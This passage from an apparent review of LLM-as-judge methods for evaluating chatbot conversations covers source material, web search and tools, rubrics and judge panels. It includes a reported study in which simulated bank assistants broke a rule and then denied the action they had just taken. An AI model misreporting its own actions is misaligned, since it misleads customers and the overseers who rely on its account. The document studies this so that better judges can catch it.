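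Both tests favour judges that see the source, because the labels record whether an answer agrees with it. A judge that correctly recognised a claim as true would lose points if the source did not support the claim. Three judges are also too few to show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do when given only the answer.

Without the source, a judge can also be too harsh. On news summaries from the FRANK dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash without the article flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and 31% of the correct ones. The article therefore reduced false alarms but did not help the judge catch more errors. The prompt listed types of error to look for, which may be why this judge flagged nearly everything without the article, while judges in other studies accepted too much.

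### Source material for conversations

The benefit was small in the only dialogue test that Kumar and colleagues ran. The judge saw a conversation and a reply, with or without the relevant facts, and decided whether the reply contained a hallucination. Balanced accuracy was 0.614 without the facts and 0.639 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge could not use so much material, but they did not test this.

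Even with the right document, a judge has to find the part that applies to each turn. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 318 simulated customer service conversations about flights, healthcare and insurance. They replaced some rules on the chatbot's rule sheet with wrong ones, so they knew which turns broke the original rules. The judge received the original sheet. For each chatbot turn, it had to name the rule that applied and decide whether the chatbot had broken it.

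Gemini 3 Pro detected 91% to 95% of the violations, depending on the industry, but judged every turn correctly in only 49% to 57% of conversations. GPT-5 detected 78% to 84% of the violations and judged every turn correctly in 28% to 47% of conversations. Conversations averaged about 17 turns. If errors were independent, a judge that was right on 97% of turns would get only about 60% of 17-turn conversations entirely right.

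These scores also understate how often the judge's verdicts were correct, because the judge had to name the right rule as well. In one insurance conversation, the chatbot transferred the caller to a person and said goodbye politely. The judge correctly found no violation but named the rule about transfers instead of the one about ending a call, so the turn counted as an error.

A judge could also miss a real violation by choosing the wrong rule. Yang and colleagues reviewed 256 violations that GPT-5 had missed, and in 70% of them it had matched the turn to the wrong rule. In others, it accepted something similar to what the rule required, such as continuing the conversation when the chatbot should have transferred the user to a person. These violations were harder to detect than usual because the researchers kept only ones that another automated judge had missed. The researchers did not test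 the judges without the rule sheet, so the study does not measure how much the sheet helped.

For a chatbot that can take actions, the source material should include a log of what it did. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran 3,120 two-turn conversations with language models acting as assistants at a simulated bank. The assistant broke a bank rule in 287 of them. Two judges that could see the log agreed that in 26% of these cases, the assistant denied doing what it had just done. Typically, a customer asked to cancel a loan after the 14-day limit, and the assistant cancelled it. When the customer then asked for an exception, the assistant replied that the period had expired and it could not cancel the loan.

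A judge that saw only this transcript would record a correct refusal. Judges that also had the log could detect the problem fairly reliably. Huyut labeled 100 conversations without seeing the judges' labels, and the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.81 when a denial was counted only if both judges reported it. The 26% figure is rough because the customer's second message was scripted and often assumed that the assistant had refused, which may have prompted the denial.

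### How much of the source to supply

A judge may need only a small part of the source. Kumar and colleagues compared several ways of presenting the retrieved passages for 166 RAGTruth answers, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The most relevant part was the three sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source.

| Source in the prompt | Errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
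|---|---|---|
| All of it | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| The most relevant 11% | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Everything except that 11% | 87.0% | Almost three times as many as with all of it |
| All of it, with numbered sentences and a citation for each complaint | 92.2% | 2.88 |

When the judge saw only the most relevant sentences, 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as with the whole source but raised more false alarms. Without those sentences, it still found 87% of the errors because it objected to so much of each answer. The share of errors found is therefore a poor measure of a judge unless false alarms are also reported.

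Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite them reduced false alarms by about 14%, while error detection fell by only half a point. Numbered citations also make the judge's complaints easier for a person to check. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging did not help. On summaries of long documents, it lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were mostly faithful.

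Adding irrelevant documents to the true source harmed the judge's accuracy less than replacing it with the wrong source. On a larger set of RAGTruth answers, the judge found 92.3% of the errors with the true source alone, 90.3% with 2 irrelevant documents added, 88.7% with 5 and 87.3% with 10. Given only a source from another question, the judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. A developer who is unsure which passage applies should therefore include several candidates rather than a single one that may be wrong.

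These figures rely on a small language model to match the problems the judge reported with the errors the annotators marked, and no person checked its output. The results also come from answers to single questions. In a long conversation, a claim may make sense only with earlier turns, so a program that selects the nearest sentences could miss the relevant ones.

Adding a correct reference answer to the source can make the judge worse. On the FRANK news summaries, the article raised the judge's precision, the share of flagged sentences that really contained errors, from 0.544 to 0.739. When the judge also received a correct reference summary, precision fell to 0.579. The reference thus removed 82% of the gain:

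(0.739 − 0.579) / (0.739 − 0.544) = 0.82

The judge wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article. On questions with a single right answer, however, adding the reference to the source raised balanced accuracy by 0.05.

### Revising a reply on the judge's feedback

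A judge without the source can do more harm if a model acts on its criticism. Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length or format. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, wrote 1,080 responses that had to meet 1,664 requirements in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash criticised the responses, each model revised its own, and the program checked them again.

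| Feedback to the model | Requirements met afterwards | Requirements broken by the revision |
|---|---|---|
| From a judge that saw only the response | 70% | 331 |
| None, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 56 |
| From a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% | 64 |
| A list of failed requirements from the program | 90% | 13 |

The responses met 84% of the requirements before revision. With feedback from the judge that saw only the response, the models fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331, and the models broke the other 146 while making other changes. On a subset of 300 responses, repeating the process for three rounds lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

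Most deployed judges would see at least the user's request, so Kumar and colleagues also tested a less extreme case. They gave the judge the request with all the checkable requirements removed, as if those were in a system prompt. Acting on the judge's feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points. A judge that sees a customer's question but not the company's rules for answering it is in a similar position.

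On factual questions, feedback from a judge that saw the question and answer but not the source reduced the share of correct answers from 77% to 73%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback reduced it to 74%, so most of the loss may have come from the revision itself. On arithmetic problems, the instruction alone did the most harm, reducing the share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%, while feedback from a judge that had not seen the problem reduced it to 85%. Asking a model to revise by default is therefore risky when its answer may already be right.

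Models may damage good work because they accept a claim that it is faulty. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes research by Mao and colleagues in which agents on six kinds of task damaged work known to be correct after being told it was faulty. A chatbot could likewise spoil a correct reply by rewriting it to satisfy a judge that lacked the relevant policy.

Supplying the source did not guarantee useful feedback. On IFEval, feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash was little better than an instruction to revise, and solutions to the arithmetic problems were slightly worse than before. Claude Haiku 4.5's feedback improved results on all three tasks by 6 to 16 percentage points when it had the source. Without the source, its feedback lowered results on all three, although the loss on arithmetic could have been due to chance. Some judgments therefore require the source,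 but the judge must also use it accurately.

Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions before most of these experiments. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met their numerical thresholds and 50 went in the expected direction. Most of the successes were broad contrasts, such as better judgments with the source than without it. Most of the quantitative predictions from their theory of information failed. The prediction about the most relevant 11% of the source missed its threshold because false alarms rose. The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot yet verify when they were made. The evidence that judges need the source is strong for factual checks on single answers, but the exact gains may not carry over to dialogue.

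### Support by a source is not truth

When a judge compares a reply with a document, it measures support: whether the document backs up what the reply states. In the ferry example, the company has moved its car check-in deadline from 30 minutes before departure to 60. Support and truth can then come apart:

| Page in the judge's prompt | Deadline in the reply | Supported by the page | True |
|---|---|---|---|
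| Current page, 60 minutes | 60 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Old page, 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Yes | No |
| Old page, 30 minutes | 60 minutes | No | Yes |
| Current page, 60 minutes | 30 minutes | No | No |

A judge given the old page would accept the reply that makes the user miss the ferry and reject the correct one, even if it checked perfectly whether the page supports each reply. A current page can also mislead the judge if it covers a different case, such as the deadline for foot passengers.

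*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measures support and correctness separately for JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. The chatbot is part of an app that computer science students and staff at MacEwan University in Canada built, but no university uses the app yet. It retrieves passages from a small collection of policy documents and bases its replies on them. The researchers tested it on 43 questions they wrote themselves, not on real conversations. Three people and a judge, GPT-5.4, rated each reply from 0 to 2 on each measure. The judge's prompt included the retrieved passages.

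| Quality | Kappa between the judge and the human median | Average kappa between two people | Human average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.400 | 0.87 | 1.63 | 1.67 |
| Correctness | 0.144 | 0.60 | 1.24 | 1.44 |

The judge was worse than a person at rating both qualities, especially correctness, where it matched the human median rating on only 18 of the 43 replies. People also found it harder to agree on correctness than on the other quality.

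Human raters also found that supported replies are not always correct. All ten replies about the rules for postponing an exam received full marks for support but averaged only 1.37 out of 2 for correctness. A reply can repeat a policy accurately and still leave out a condition or fail to answer the question.

Poor retrieval is unlikely to explain most of the judge's errors, because the retrieved text included at least one relevant passage for 32 of the 36 questions that the documents could answer. The judge may instead have treated supported replies as correct, which would fit its generous ratings, but Farinas and colleagues did not test this.

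The kappa of 0.144 for correctness is also unstable. It rose to 0.463 when the researchers ran the same language model at full numerical precision on another service, while kappa for support barely changed, from 0.400 to 0.389. Human ratings for correctness rose from 1.24 to 1.43, but the judge's ratings rose much less, so a developer who relied on the judge would have underestimated the improvement. The study's 43 questions are too few to establish how well judges rate correctness in general, but the results do show that agreement on support may be a poor guide to agreement on correctness.

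High average scores can also make it hard to tell whether a judge detects unsupported replies. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three people and a judge rated 100 replies from a retrieval system in commercial use. The rank correlation for support was 0.59, but the human ratings averaged 4.78 out of 5, so the sample contained few poorly supported replies.

Some evaluations measure whether the source text supports a reply but call this something else. In *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026), the judge rated "correctness" against the retrieved text, so a reply that repeated an error in that text could get full marks.

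The problem can also arise when a program generated the source. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) tested a system that answered questions from wiki pages that a language model had compiled from research papers. A claim could match the wiki page even if the page misrepresented the paper. In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that calls analysis tools to explain the predictions of other AI models. More than 90% of its answers matched the tools' output, but the test did not cover whether the tools had explained the predictions correctly.

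A developer can check both support and truth by giving the judge two pages, the one the chatbot retrieved and a current one that a person has verified, and asking for a separate verdict on each. If the ferry reply matches an outdated retrieved page but contradicts the current one, the chatbot used its source faithfully and the developer needs to fix the retrieval system. If the reply contradicts both pages, the chatbot misread its source or ignored it. Someone has to keep the verified page up to date, unless the judge can look up the current deadline itself.

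## Giving the judge search and checking tools

A judge without a reference answer or source can use tools to gather its own evidence. A web search might find a ferry company's current timetable, and a chess engine can settle chess questions that no web page answers. Search has greatly improved judges' agreement with people on short factual answers. Conversations are harder to check because the judge must first work out what each sentence claims, and no tool can verify some of what a chatbot tells a user.

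### A judge that searches the web

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *SAGE*, describe a judge that searches the web several times before it decides whether an answer is correct. It works as follows:

1. The judge writes a search query. In the first round it uses only the question, so a wrong answer cannot steer the search.
2. A search engine returns up to three snippets, which are short extracts from web pages.
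3. The judge summarises the snippets.
4. The judge compares the summary with the candidate's answer. It notes whether the evidence supports the answer, contradicts it or leaves the matter open, and what is still missing.
5. A program saves the query, the summary and these notes in a memory, which the judge uses to write a better query in the next round.
6. After three rounds, the judge reads the whole memory and returns a verdict of true or false with an explanation. If the evidence is inconclusive, it may rely on its own knowledge.

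One question was when a pitcher last threw a perfect game in baseball, in which no opposing batter reaches base. The candidate answered that Félix Hernández did so on 15 August 2012. The judge's first search found that Domingo Germán had thrown one on 28 June 2023, and the judge recorded in its notes that the answer was outdated. It then searched for perfect games after 2012 and marked the answer false.

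The test used single questions, not dialogue, from two datasets. AmbigQA contains questions with more than one possible reading, and HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several sources. GPT-4o-mini, which the paper's tables label "GPT-4o", both wrote and judged the answers. The table below shows the agreement (kappa) between the judge's verdicts and the majority verdict of three people on 300 answers from each dataset.

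| How the judge worked | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| No search, majority of ten verdicts | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| One search, then a verdict | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One full round | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three full rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single search produced about half of the total improvement on AmbigQA and nearly two thirds on HotpotQA. It helped more than asking the judge ten times, which adds no new information. A fourth round lowered agreement, which Badshah and colleagues attribute to redundant and irrelevant material in the prompt.

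The kappa of 0.91 is the best case. When the same judge graded answers by two other models, its kappas on AmbigQA were 0.75 and 0.80. Switching the search engine to Tavily lowered the 0.91 to 0.70. The three people had kappas of at least 0.95 with one another, but they had reference answers. A GPT-4 judge with those references had kappas of 0.70 on AmbigQA and 0.77 on HotpotQA, so search was a reasonable substitute for a reference. Both datasets consist of questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, and a small ferry company's rules may be harder to find.

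Search also reduced GPT-3.5's tendency to accept too many answers. The model accepted 81% of its own AmbigQA answers without search and 64% with it, while the GPT-4 judge with references accepted 67%.

Grading each answer took ten calls to the language model and three searches. With GPT-4o-mini, this cost about $0.0043 per answer, or roughly $1.28 for 300. It took about 26 seconds per answer, compared with less than 2 seconds for a judge without search. The delay hardly matters for grading stored conversations, because a developer can grade many at once.

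### Why the searching judge still made mistakes

Badshah and colleagues examined 100 answers on which the judge disagreed with the human majority. Their five categories cover 90 of them:

| Main cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The judge reasoned badly from accurate evidence | 32 |
| The judge misread the question | 23 |
| The search found too little | 15 |
| The judge invented support when the evidence was unclear | 13 |
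| The sources conflicted | 7 |

Missing or conflicting evidence accounts for only 22 of the cases, so a better search engine alone would probably not fix most of the errors.

The candidate's answer can also influence later searches, because the judge's notes discuss it. One question was when the new Royal Liverpool Hospital opened "before redevelopment", and the candidate answered 2022. The first search found the right year, 1978. The second search, which included 2022 in the query, found that the hospital had reopened that year, and the judge accepted the candidate's answer.

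In another case, the candidate stated that the actor Donnie Yen had won a martial arts tournament several times. The search found nothing about his victories, and the judge rejected an answer that people had accepted. A judge that must choose between true and false cannot report that it found no evidence.

Some of the 100 disagreements may not be errors by the judge. One question asked who first communicated by wireless telegraphy, and the candidate answer was Guglielmo Marconi. The judge found earlier demonstrations, including one by Jagadish Chandra Bose in 1895, and rejected the answer. Badshah and colleagues count this as bad reasoning, but the rejection is defensible. The human raters mainly followed the reference answers, so a judge's measured agreement falls when it finds something that a reference leaves out.

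The date of the search matters too. Another test question asked where EMNLP, a conference on language processing, takes place "this year". The right answer was Suzhou in 2025 and a city in Hungary in 2026, so a judge that searched in 2026 might reject a correct reply from 2025. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the judge the date of the conversation and keeping copies of the pages it used.

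### Checking a longer text claim by claim

A single verdict suits a short answer, but a longer reply can mix true and false statements. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents ACT-Eval, a method that grades explanations of chess moves by splitting them into single claims and checking each one. Chess suits this approach because a program can determine exactly where a piece stands and which squares it attacks, and a chess engine can calculate how good a move is.

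ACT-Eval has three stages. First, a language model splits the explanation into claims, and each claim into parts small enough to check. Second, the judge, GPT-5.4, checks these parts. It has more than 15 tools, including one that lists the legal moves and one that gets the engine's evaluation. Third, the judge compares the explanation with points from expert commentary on the same move.

One claim was that moving the queen to the square e4 centralised it, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared an advance along the e-file, the column containing e4. A board query confirmed that the queen had moved to the centre, but the queen did not attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocked the file. ACT-Eval accepts a claim only if every part is true, so it rejected this one.

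The third stage is necessary because an explanation can be accurate and still miss the point. In one position, a queen check left the opponent only one good reply, after which a rook capture would win the opponent's queen. One explanation included both the single good reply and the rook capture. Another covered the attack on the king at length, and its individual claims were defensible, but it included neither fact and none of the experts' points.

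Hebbar and colleagues compared ACT-Eval with an earlier judge, GCC-Eval, which gives overall scores. GCC-Eval gave one fluent explanation 4.9 out of 5 although two of its three factual claims were false. The prompt included the engine's output and a human commentary as evidence, but GCC-Eval did not check the claims one at a time.

This comparison is somewhat unfair because GCC-Eval scores relevance and completeness, and a false claim can be relevant. But a developer who took the 4.9 as a sign of accuracy would be badly misled, and this was not an isolated case. ACT-Eval found 451 explanations in which at least half of the checked parts were false, and GCC-Eval gave a third of them at least 4 out of 5 for relevance.

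### Trusting the errors but not the approvals

Four strong amateur chess players checked 50 of the claims that ACT-Eval had judged, without seeing its verdicts. ACT-Eval had rejected 35 and accepted 15. The players agreed with 83% to 94% of the rejections, depending on the player, but with only 14% to 57% of the acceptances.

Fifteen accepted claims are too few for a precise estimate. The comparison was also strict, because the researchers followed ACT-Eval's rule and counted a claim as incorrect if a player called it "mostly correct". The players also disagreed on 9% to 27% of the claims. Even so, a developer using such a judge can act on the errors it reports but should not treat the remaining claims as verified.

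The tools helped the judge find errors. All four players were highly confident that 29 of the claims were wrong. The judge missed 6 of these (21%) with tools and 14 (48%) without them.

The judge also rejected some valid claims after misreading correct tool output. One explanation included the claim that White could not prevent a black knight from reaching the square b4. The judge tried several replies by White, found that the knight could still reach b4, and marked the claim false even though this evidence supported it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging the same claim, tested a move that would stop the knight and accepted the claim because the move seriously weakened White's position.

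The choice of judge changed the measured error rates. GPT-5.4 found errors in 7.5% of the checked parts of Gemini's explanations, while Gemini found them in 3.2%. In GPT-5.4's explanations, GPT-5.4 found errors in 9.5% of the checked parts and Gemini found them in 12.8%. Both judges ranked the three models they compared in the same order, with Gemini the most accurate.

SAGE and ACT-Eval differ mainly in the accuracy and range of their evidence. SAGE can check almost any fact published online, but its snippets may be incomplete, outdated or contradictory. ACT-Eval's board queries return exact answers, but only to questions about chess. The judge still made mistakes with exact evidence, because it had to choose the right query and interpret the result.

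A judge of dialogue could combine search with calculation. For example, it could look up the ferry company's deadline and use a calculator to confirm that 60 minutes before a 22:00 departure is 21:00.

### Claims that depend on earlier turns

Neither SAGE nor ACT-Eval was tested on dialogue, where a sentence often makes no sense by itself. If the ferry assistant writes "arrive by 21:30", the judge can check this only after adding the company, the 22:00 sailing and the car from earlier in the conversation. ACT-Eval handles a similar problem by repeating the full sequence of moves in each claim.

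*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) checks claims in conversations turn by turn. It splits each assistant turn into claims, using the earlier conversation to fill in names and other missing details. It then compares each claim with a supplied document and with claims it has kept from earlier turns, but does not search the web.

VISTA's verdicts are more accurate when the model is given the earlier conversation while splitting a turn into claims. On FaithDial, a set of conversations based on Wikipedia passages, VISTA with DeepSeek V3 correctly judged whether a turn was fully supported 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.2% when the splitting step left out the earlier conversation. When asked for a single verdict on the whole turn, the same model was correct 55.5% of the time.

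Removing the claims VISTA keeps from earlier turns made no difference on FaithDial, because the document usually contained what the judge needed. But these claims matter in some cases. In one conversation, the assistant repeated that Elvis was the king of rock and roll while the current document covered only Michael Jackson. VISTA could confirm the statement using the same claim from an earlier turn.

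Splitting a conversation into separate claims can also hide a contradiction. Suppose an assistant says its brother lives out of town and later says its brother lives in the city. Both statements clearly refer to the same brother in the conversation, but as separate claims they could describe two. Lewis and colleagues tested this problem on 500 dialogues, half of which contained a contradiction. With GPT-5 as the judge, VISTA had an F1 of 0.25. F1 rose to 0.86 when the judge also saw the full conversation while checking each claim.

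GPT-5 did slightly better still, with an F1 of 0.89, when it read the whole conversation and gave one verdict without claim splitting. Three of the four other judges did clearly better when given both the separate claims and the full conversation. A strong judge may therefore need claim splitting to check outside facts but not to find contradictions.

### Claims about people, and opinions

If the assistant writes "since you are bringing your car", the judge has to check the user's earlier messages, because a search engine cannot confirm how the user is travelling. Other statements, such as "you will love the night crossing", cannot be checked against any evidence.

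VISTA puts opinions and personal experiences in a category of their own, called "out of scope". It also separates claims that the evidence contradicts, claims that lack evidence, and statements in which the assistant admits that it does not know. Three linguistics students labelled 888 claims from 140 conversations in this way:

| Label | Claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 418 |
| Out of scope | 227 |
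| Lacking evidence | 213 |
| Admission of not knowing | 22 |
| Contradicted | 8 |

Only 25% of the claims here lacked evidence or contradicted it, but a checker that counted every unsupported claim as an error would report an error rate of 53%. The difference consists of opinions, personal remarks and honest admissions, many of which would be acceptable in conversation.

Judges are less reliable at making these distinctions than at finding turns with a problem. When GPT-5 only had to decide whether everything in a turn had support, it matched the students on 92.5% of turns, although always answering "no" would have matched them on 83.3%. When it had to choose among the five labels, it chose the right one for 81.5% of claims.

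### Web search on multi-turn conversations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest equivalent of SAGE for dialogue. It tested chatbots in three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, with a language model playing the user. The chatbots had to cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming.

The judge, based on GPT-5-mini, extracts these claims and searches for the cited sources. After each search it decides whether it has enough evidence to stop, and it runs at most five searches. It can open web pages and PDF files and read the relevant passages, whereas SAGE reads only snippets.

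Reading the source matters because a chatbot can cite a real paper and misdescribe it. One chatbot correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but said that the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that do not change over time. With reasoning and web search, GPT-5.2 gave a faulty reference for 6.4% of its claims about research, but the source did not support the content of 51.6%. A judge that checked only whether the sources existed would have missed most of these failures.

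Two people checked more than 120 claims from 10 replies and agreed on a final set of labels. The table compares three automatic judges with those labels. SAFE is an older method that, like SAGE, reads only snippets.

| Comparison | Is the reference correct? | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the final labels | 94.0% | 81.8% |
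| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |

HalluHard's judge did best on the harder question, but it led SAFE by about seven claims and the OpenAI model by about four. All the claims came from replies to research questions, so the test does not measure how well the judge handles law or medicine. The results do suggest that full texts help, as expected when the supporting passage is in a table or footnote that a snippet leaves out.

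Outside programming, the judge fails a claim if any detail of the citation is wrong or if the source supports only part of the claim, so a true statement with a faulty citation counts as an error. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had an average error rate of 30%, but the share of its statements that were false could be lower.

Fan and colleagues check at most five claims per reply to save money. This is reasonable for estimating a chatbot's average error rate, but less useful for finding a particular mistake. If a reply contains 12 claims and one is false, a random sample of five misses the false one 58% of the time.

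For programming, the judge reads the whole reply instead of separate claims, because a chatbot may define a function in one line and use it in another. If the judge searched the web for that function by name, it would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the function doesn't exist.

### Fact-checking ordinary chatbot use

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides the best evidence on everyday questions. A language model with web access checked the factual claims in replies to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. People checked some of the same claims and agreed with the model 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to find more real errors than the people did.

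The rates in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the same report, make 75% look low:

| Chatbot | Incorrect claims | Replies with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

If people checked a typical sample, 75% agreement would be very weak evidence, because two raters who each call 13% of claims false will agree at least 74% of the time. The figure would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had chosen a sample with many suspected errors. The evidence for the judge comes largely from OpenAI's own reading of the disagreements.

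The chart also shows why developers should count faulty replies as well as faulty claims. o3 had slightly fewer incorrect claims than GPT-4o but more replies with a major error. In the ferry conversation, one wrong deadline and nine true claims would give an error rate of only 10%, but the user would still miss the sailing.

### Advice with no single fact to look up

Much of what a chatbot writes is advice, which a judge can check only in part. For example, an assistant might suggest that a ferry passenger pack a warm jacket, leave it in the car and fetch it later. No web page can confirm that a warm jacket is the right thing to pack, but the judge can look up whether passengers may return to the car deck during the crossing, if it notices that the advice depends on this. A judge like HalluHard's would skip the suggestion because it extracts only claims that come with a citation.

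Splitting a reply into claims also cannot reveal what the reply leaves out. The ketogenic diet advice that lacked a warning about diabetes might have passed a check of every sentence. ACT-Eval's third stage can catch omissions, but only because experts have already written about the same chess move. In 25 test cases, its coverage scores correlated at about 0.74 with those of two players, whose own scores correlated at 0.84 with each other. For a conversation, someone would have to decide in advance what a good reply to that user should mention.

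## Rubrics, panels of judges and correction against human labels

Experts can put what they know into a rubric, which the judge then applies line by line. Developers also combine the verdicts of several judges, or use human ratings to adjust a judge's scores. A rubric can give the judge a fact it lacks, but only if the rubric's author included it. Extra judges and statistical adjustments do not give the judge missing facts, such as a ferry company's check-in deadline.

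### Criteria written for one conversation

A general criterion such as "the information is accurate" requires the judge to determine the ferry company's check-in deadline. A criterion written for this conversation, such as "states that car check-in closes 60 minutes before departure", supplies the deadline, so the judge only has to check whether the reply includes it. This suits dialogue because the criterion provides the correct answer, as a short reference answer would, but allows the rest of the reply to vary.

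*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) used such criteria to test spoken assistants. People talked to a speech model for three to eight turns, until it made a mistake such as forgetting something they had said. They then wrote yes-or-no criteria for a good final reply, 1,712 for 452 conversations. For example, if a user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for a dessert recipe, a criterion can require a recipe without nuts. In some conversations the clue is a sound, such as heavy rain in the background before the user asks what to wear. The judge graded only the text of the reply and could not hear the rain, but it could check the reply against a criterion requiring an outfit suited to wet weather.

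Gosai and colleagues found kappas between 0.77 and 0.87 between six judges and human graders on whether replies met the criteria. This agreement was higher than King and Flanigan's judge had for coherence or naturalness. Gosai and colleagues give no human baseline, but a person is unlikely to do much better.

A reply had to meet every criterion to pass, so small error rates compound here too. The best judge agreed with people on about 93% of the criteria. Conversations had an average of 3.8 criteria, so if errors were independent, the judge would agree with people on all of them only about 76% of the time (0.93^3.8).

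### Physicians' criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics for about 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria and assigned each one from −10 to 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available.

Physicians also graded some of the replies, so researchers can compare a judge with them. *MeditronFO* (2026) did this with 29,511 judgments on 3,671 conversations, each graded by two to five physicians. The measure was macro F1. For the verdict "met",

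F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the criteria that both the judge and the physician called met, FP those that only the judge called met, and FN those that only the physician called met. Macro F1 is the average of this figure and the same figure for "not met". As *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, the two verdicts count equally however common each one is, so a judge gains little by answering "met" almost every time.

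Gemma 4 31B had a macro F1 of 0.698, and physicians compared with one another had 0.672. But *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, found that judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 on 52 of the HealthBench cases, while physicians scored 0.728. A judge therefore seems to apply these criteria about as well as a single physician, but physicians often disagree about them. Two physicians who graded 911 items for the Japanese version agreed on 75.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.51.

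On the same measure, the best judge in *Audio MultiChallenge* scored 0.937. The scores probably differ because the HealthBench comparison covers general criteria that apply to many conversations, and these criteria leave more to the grader's judgment than one about a nut allergy does.

Changing the judge can also change scores unevenly. When *MeditronFO* replaced HealthBench's usual judge, GPT-4.1, with Gemma 4 31B, one model's score fell by 6.4 points on the general criteria but rose on the full benchmark. A developer can't correct for this by shifting every score by the same amount.

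### Errors that no criterion covers

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubric scores fall when a reply contains a medical error. OpenAI's o3 answered 500 HealthBench conversations, and another model inserted one error into each reply while leaving the rest almost unchanged. For instance, in a reply about a child's ear infection, it replaced acetaminophen and ibuprofen with aspirin, which can cause a dangerous condition called Reye's syndrome in children. The researchers used up to 13 kinds of error, depending on what suited the reply, and GPT-4.1 graded both versions with the original rubric.

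The two versions got the same score in 57.7% of cases, the original scored higher in 31.1%, and the version with the error scored higher in 11.2%. Random variation in grading should favour each version equally often, so the errors themselves may have lowered the score in only about 20% of cases. The table shows the results for some of the errors.

| Inserted error | Original scored higher | Same score | Version with the error scored higher |
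|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 73% | 24% | 4% |
| Wrong treatment | 61% | 34% | 6% |
| Treatment that is unsafe for this patient | 57% | 39% | 5% |
| Missing step or warning | 34% | 56% | 11% |
| Wrong dose | 20% | 69% | 12% |
| Invented study or statistic | 19% | 66% | 16% |
| Wrong numerical threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 16% | 72% | 12% |

The errors that rubrics missed could affect patients' care. Twelve doctors, medical students and other health workers reviewed 117 of the altered replies, with two reviewers for each. They said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment in 80% of their reviews, and in all of their reviews of wrong doses and thresholds.

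A physician writing a rubric can foresee that a reply might fail to send someone with chest pain to hospital, but cannot foresee every wrong number it might contain. Shorter rubrics leave out more. HealthBench Professional has about 2 criteria per task, compared with 11 on HealthBench, and the two versions got the same score on it 89.2% of the time.

In a separate test on single medical questions, Farrow and colleagues removed every criterion about a specific fact from very detailed rubrics. Among the hardest pairs of true and false answers, the share with equal scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. With only general criteria, the judge again relied on its own knowledge, and the result depended much more on which model was the judge.

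They tried two ways of catching more errors. Adding a criterion for each kind of error helped the judge catch 91% of the invented studies, but the judge also called real studies invented, especially those published after its training. The other method was a web search for each claim. On 380 pairs with equal scores, it found about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original replies. Nobody had checked the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct.

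A high rubric score therefore shows that a reply met the rubric's criteria, but not that the rest of the reply is true. If the only criterion for the ferry conversation is whether the assistant gave a check-in time, a reply with the wrong time gets full marks.

### When several judges vote

A vote among judges can correct mistakes if different judges make different ones. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

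0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right only 80% of the time. For example, when a ferry company has an unusual deadline and none of the judges has that information, all three may apply the usual 30 minutes and approve a wrong reply.

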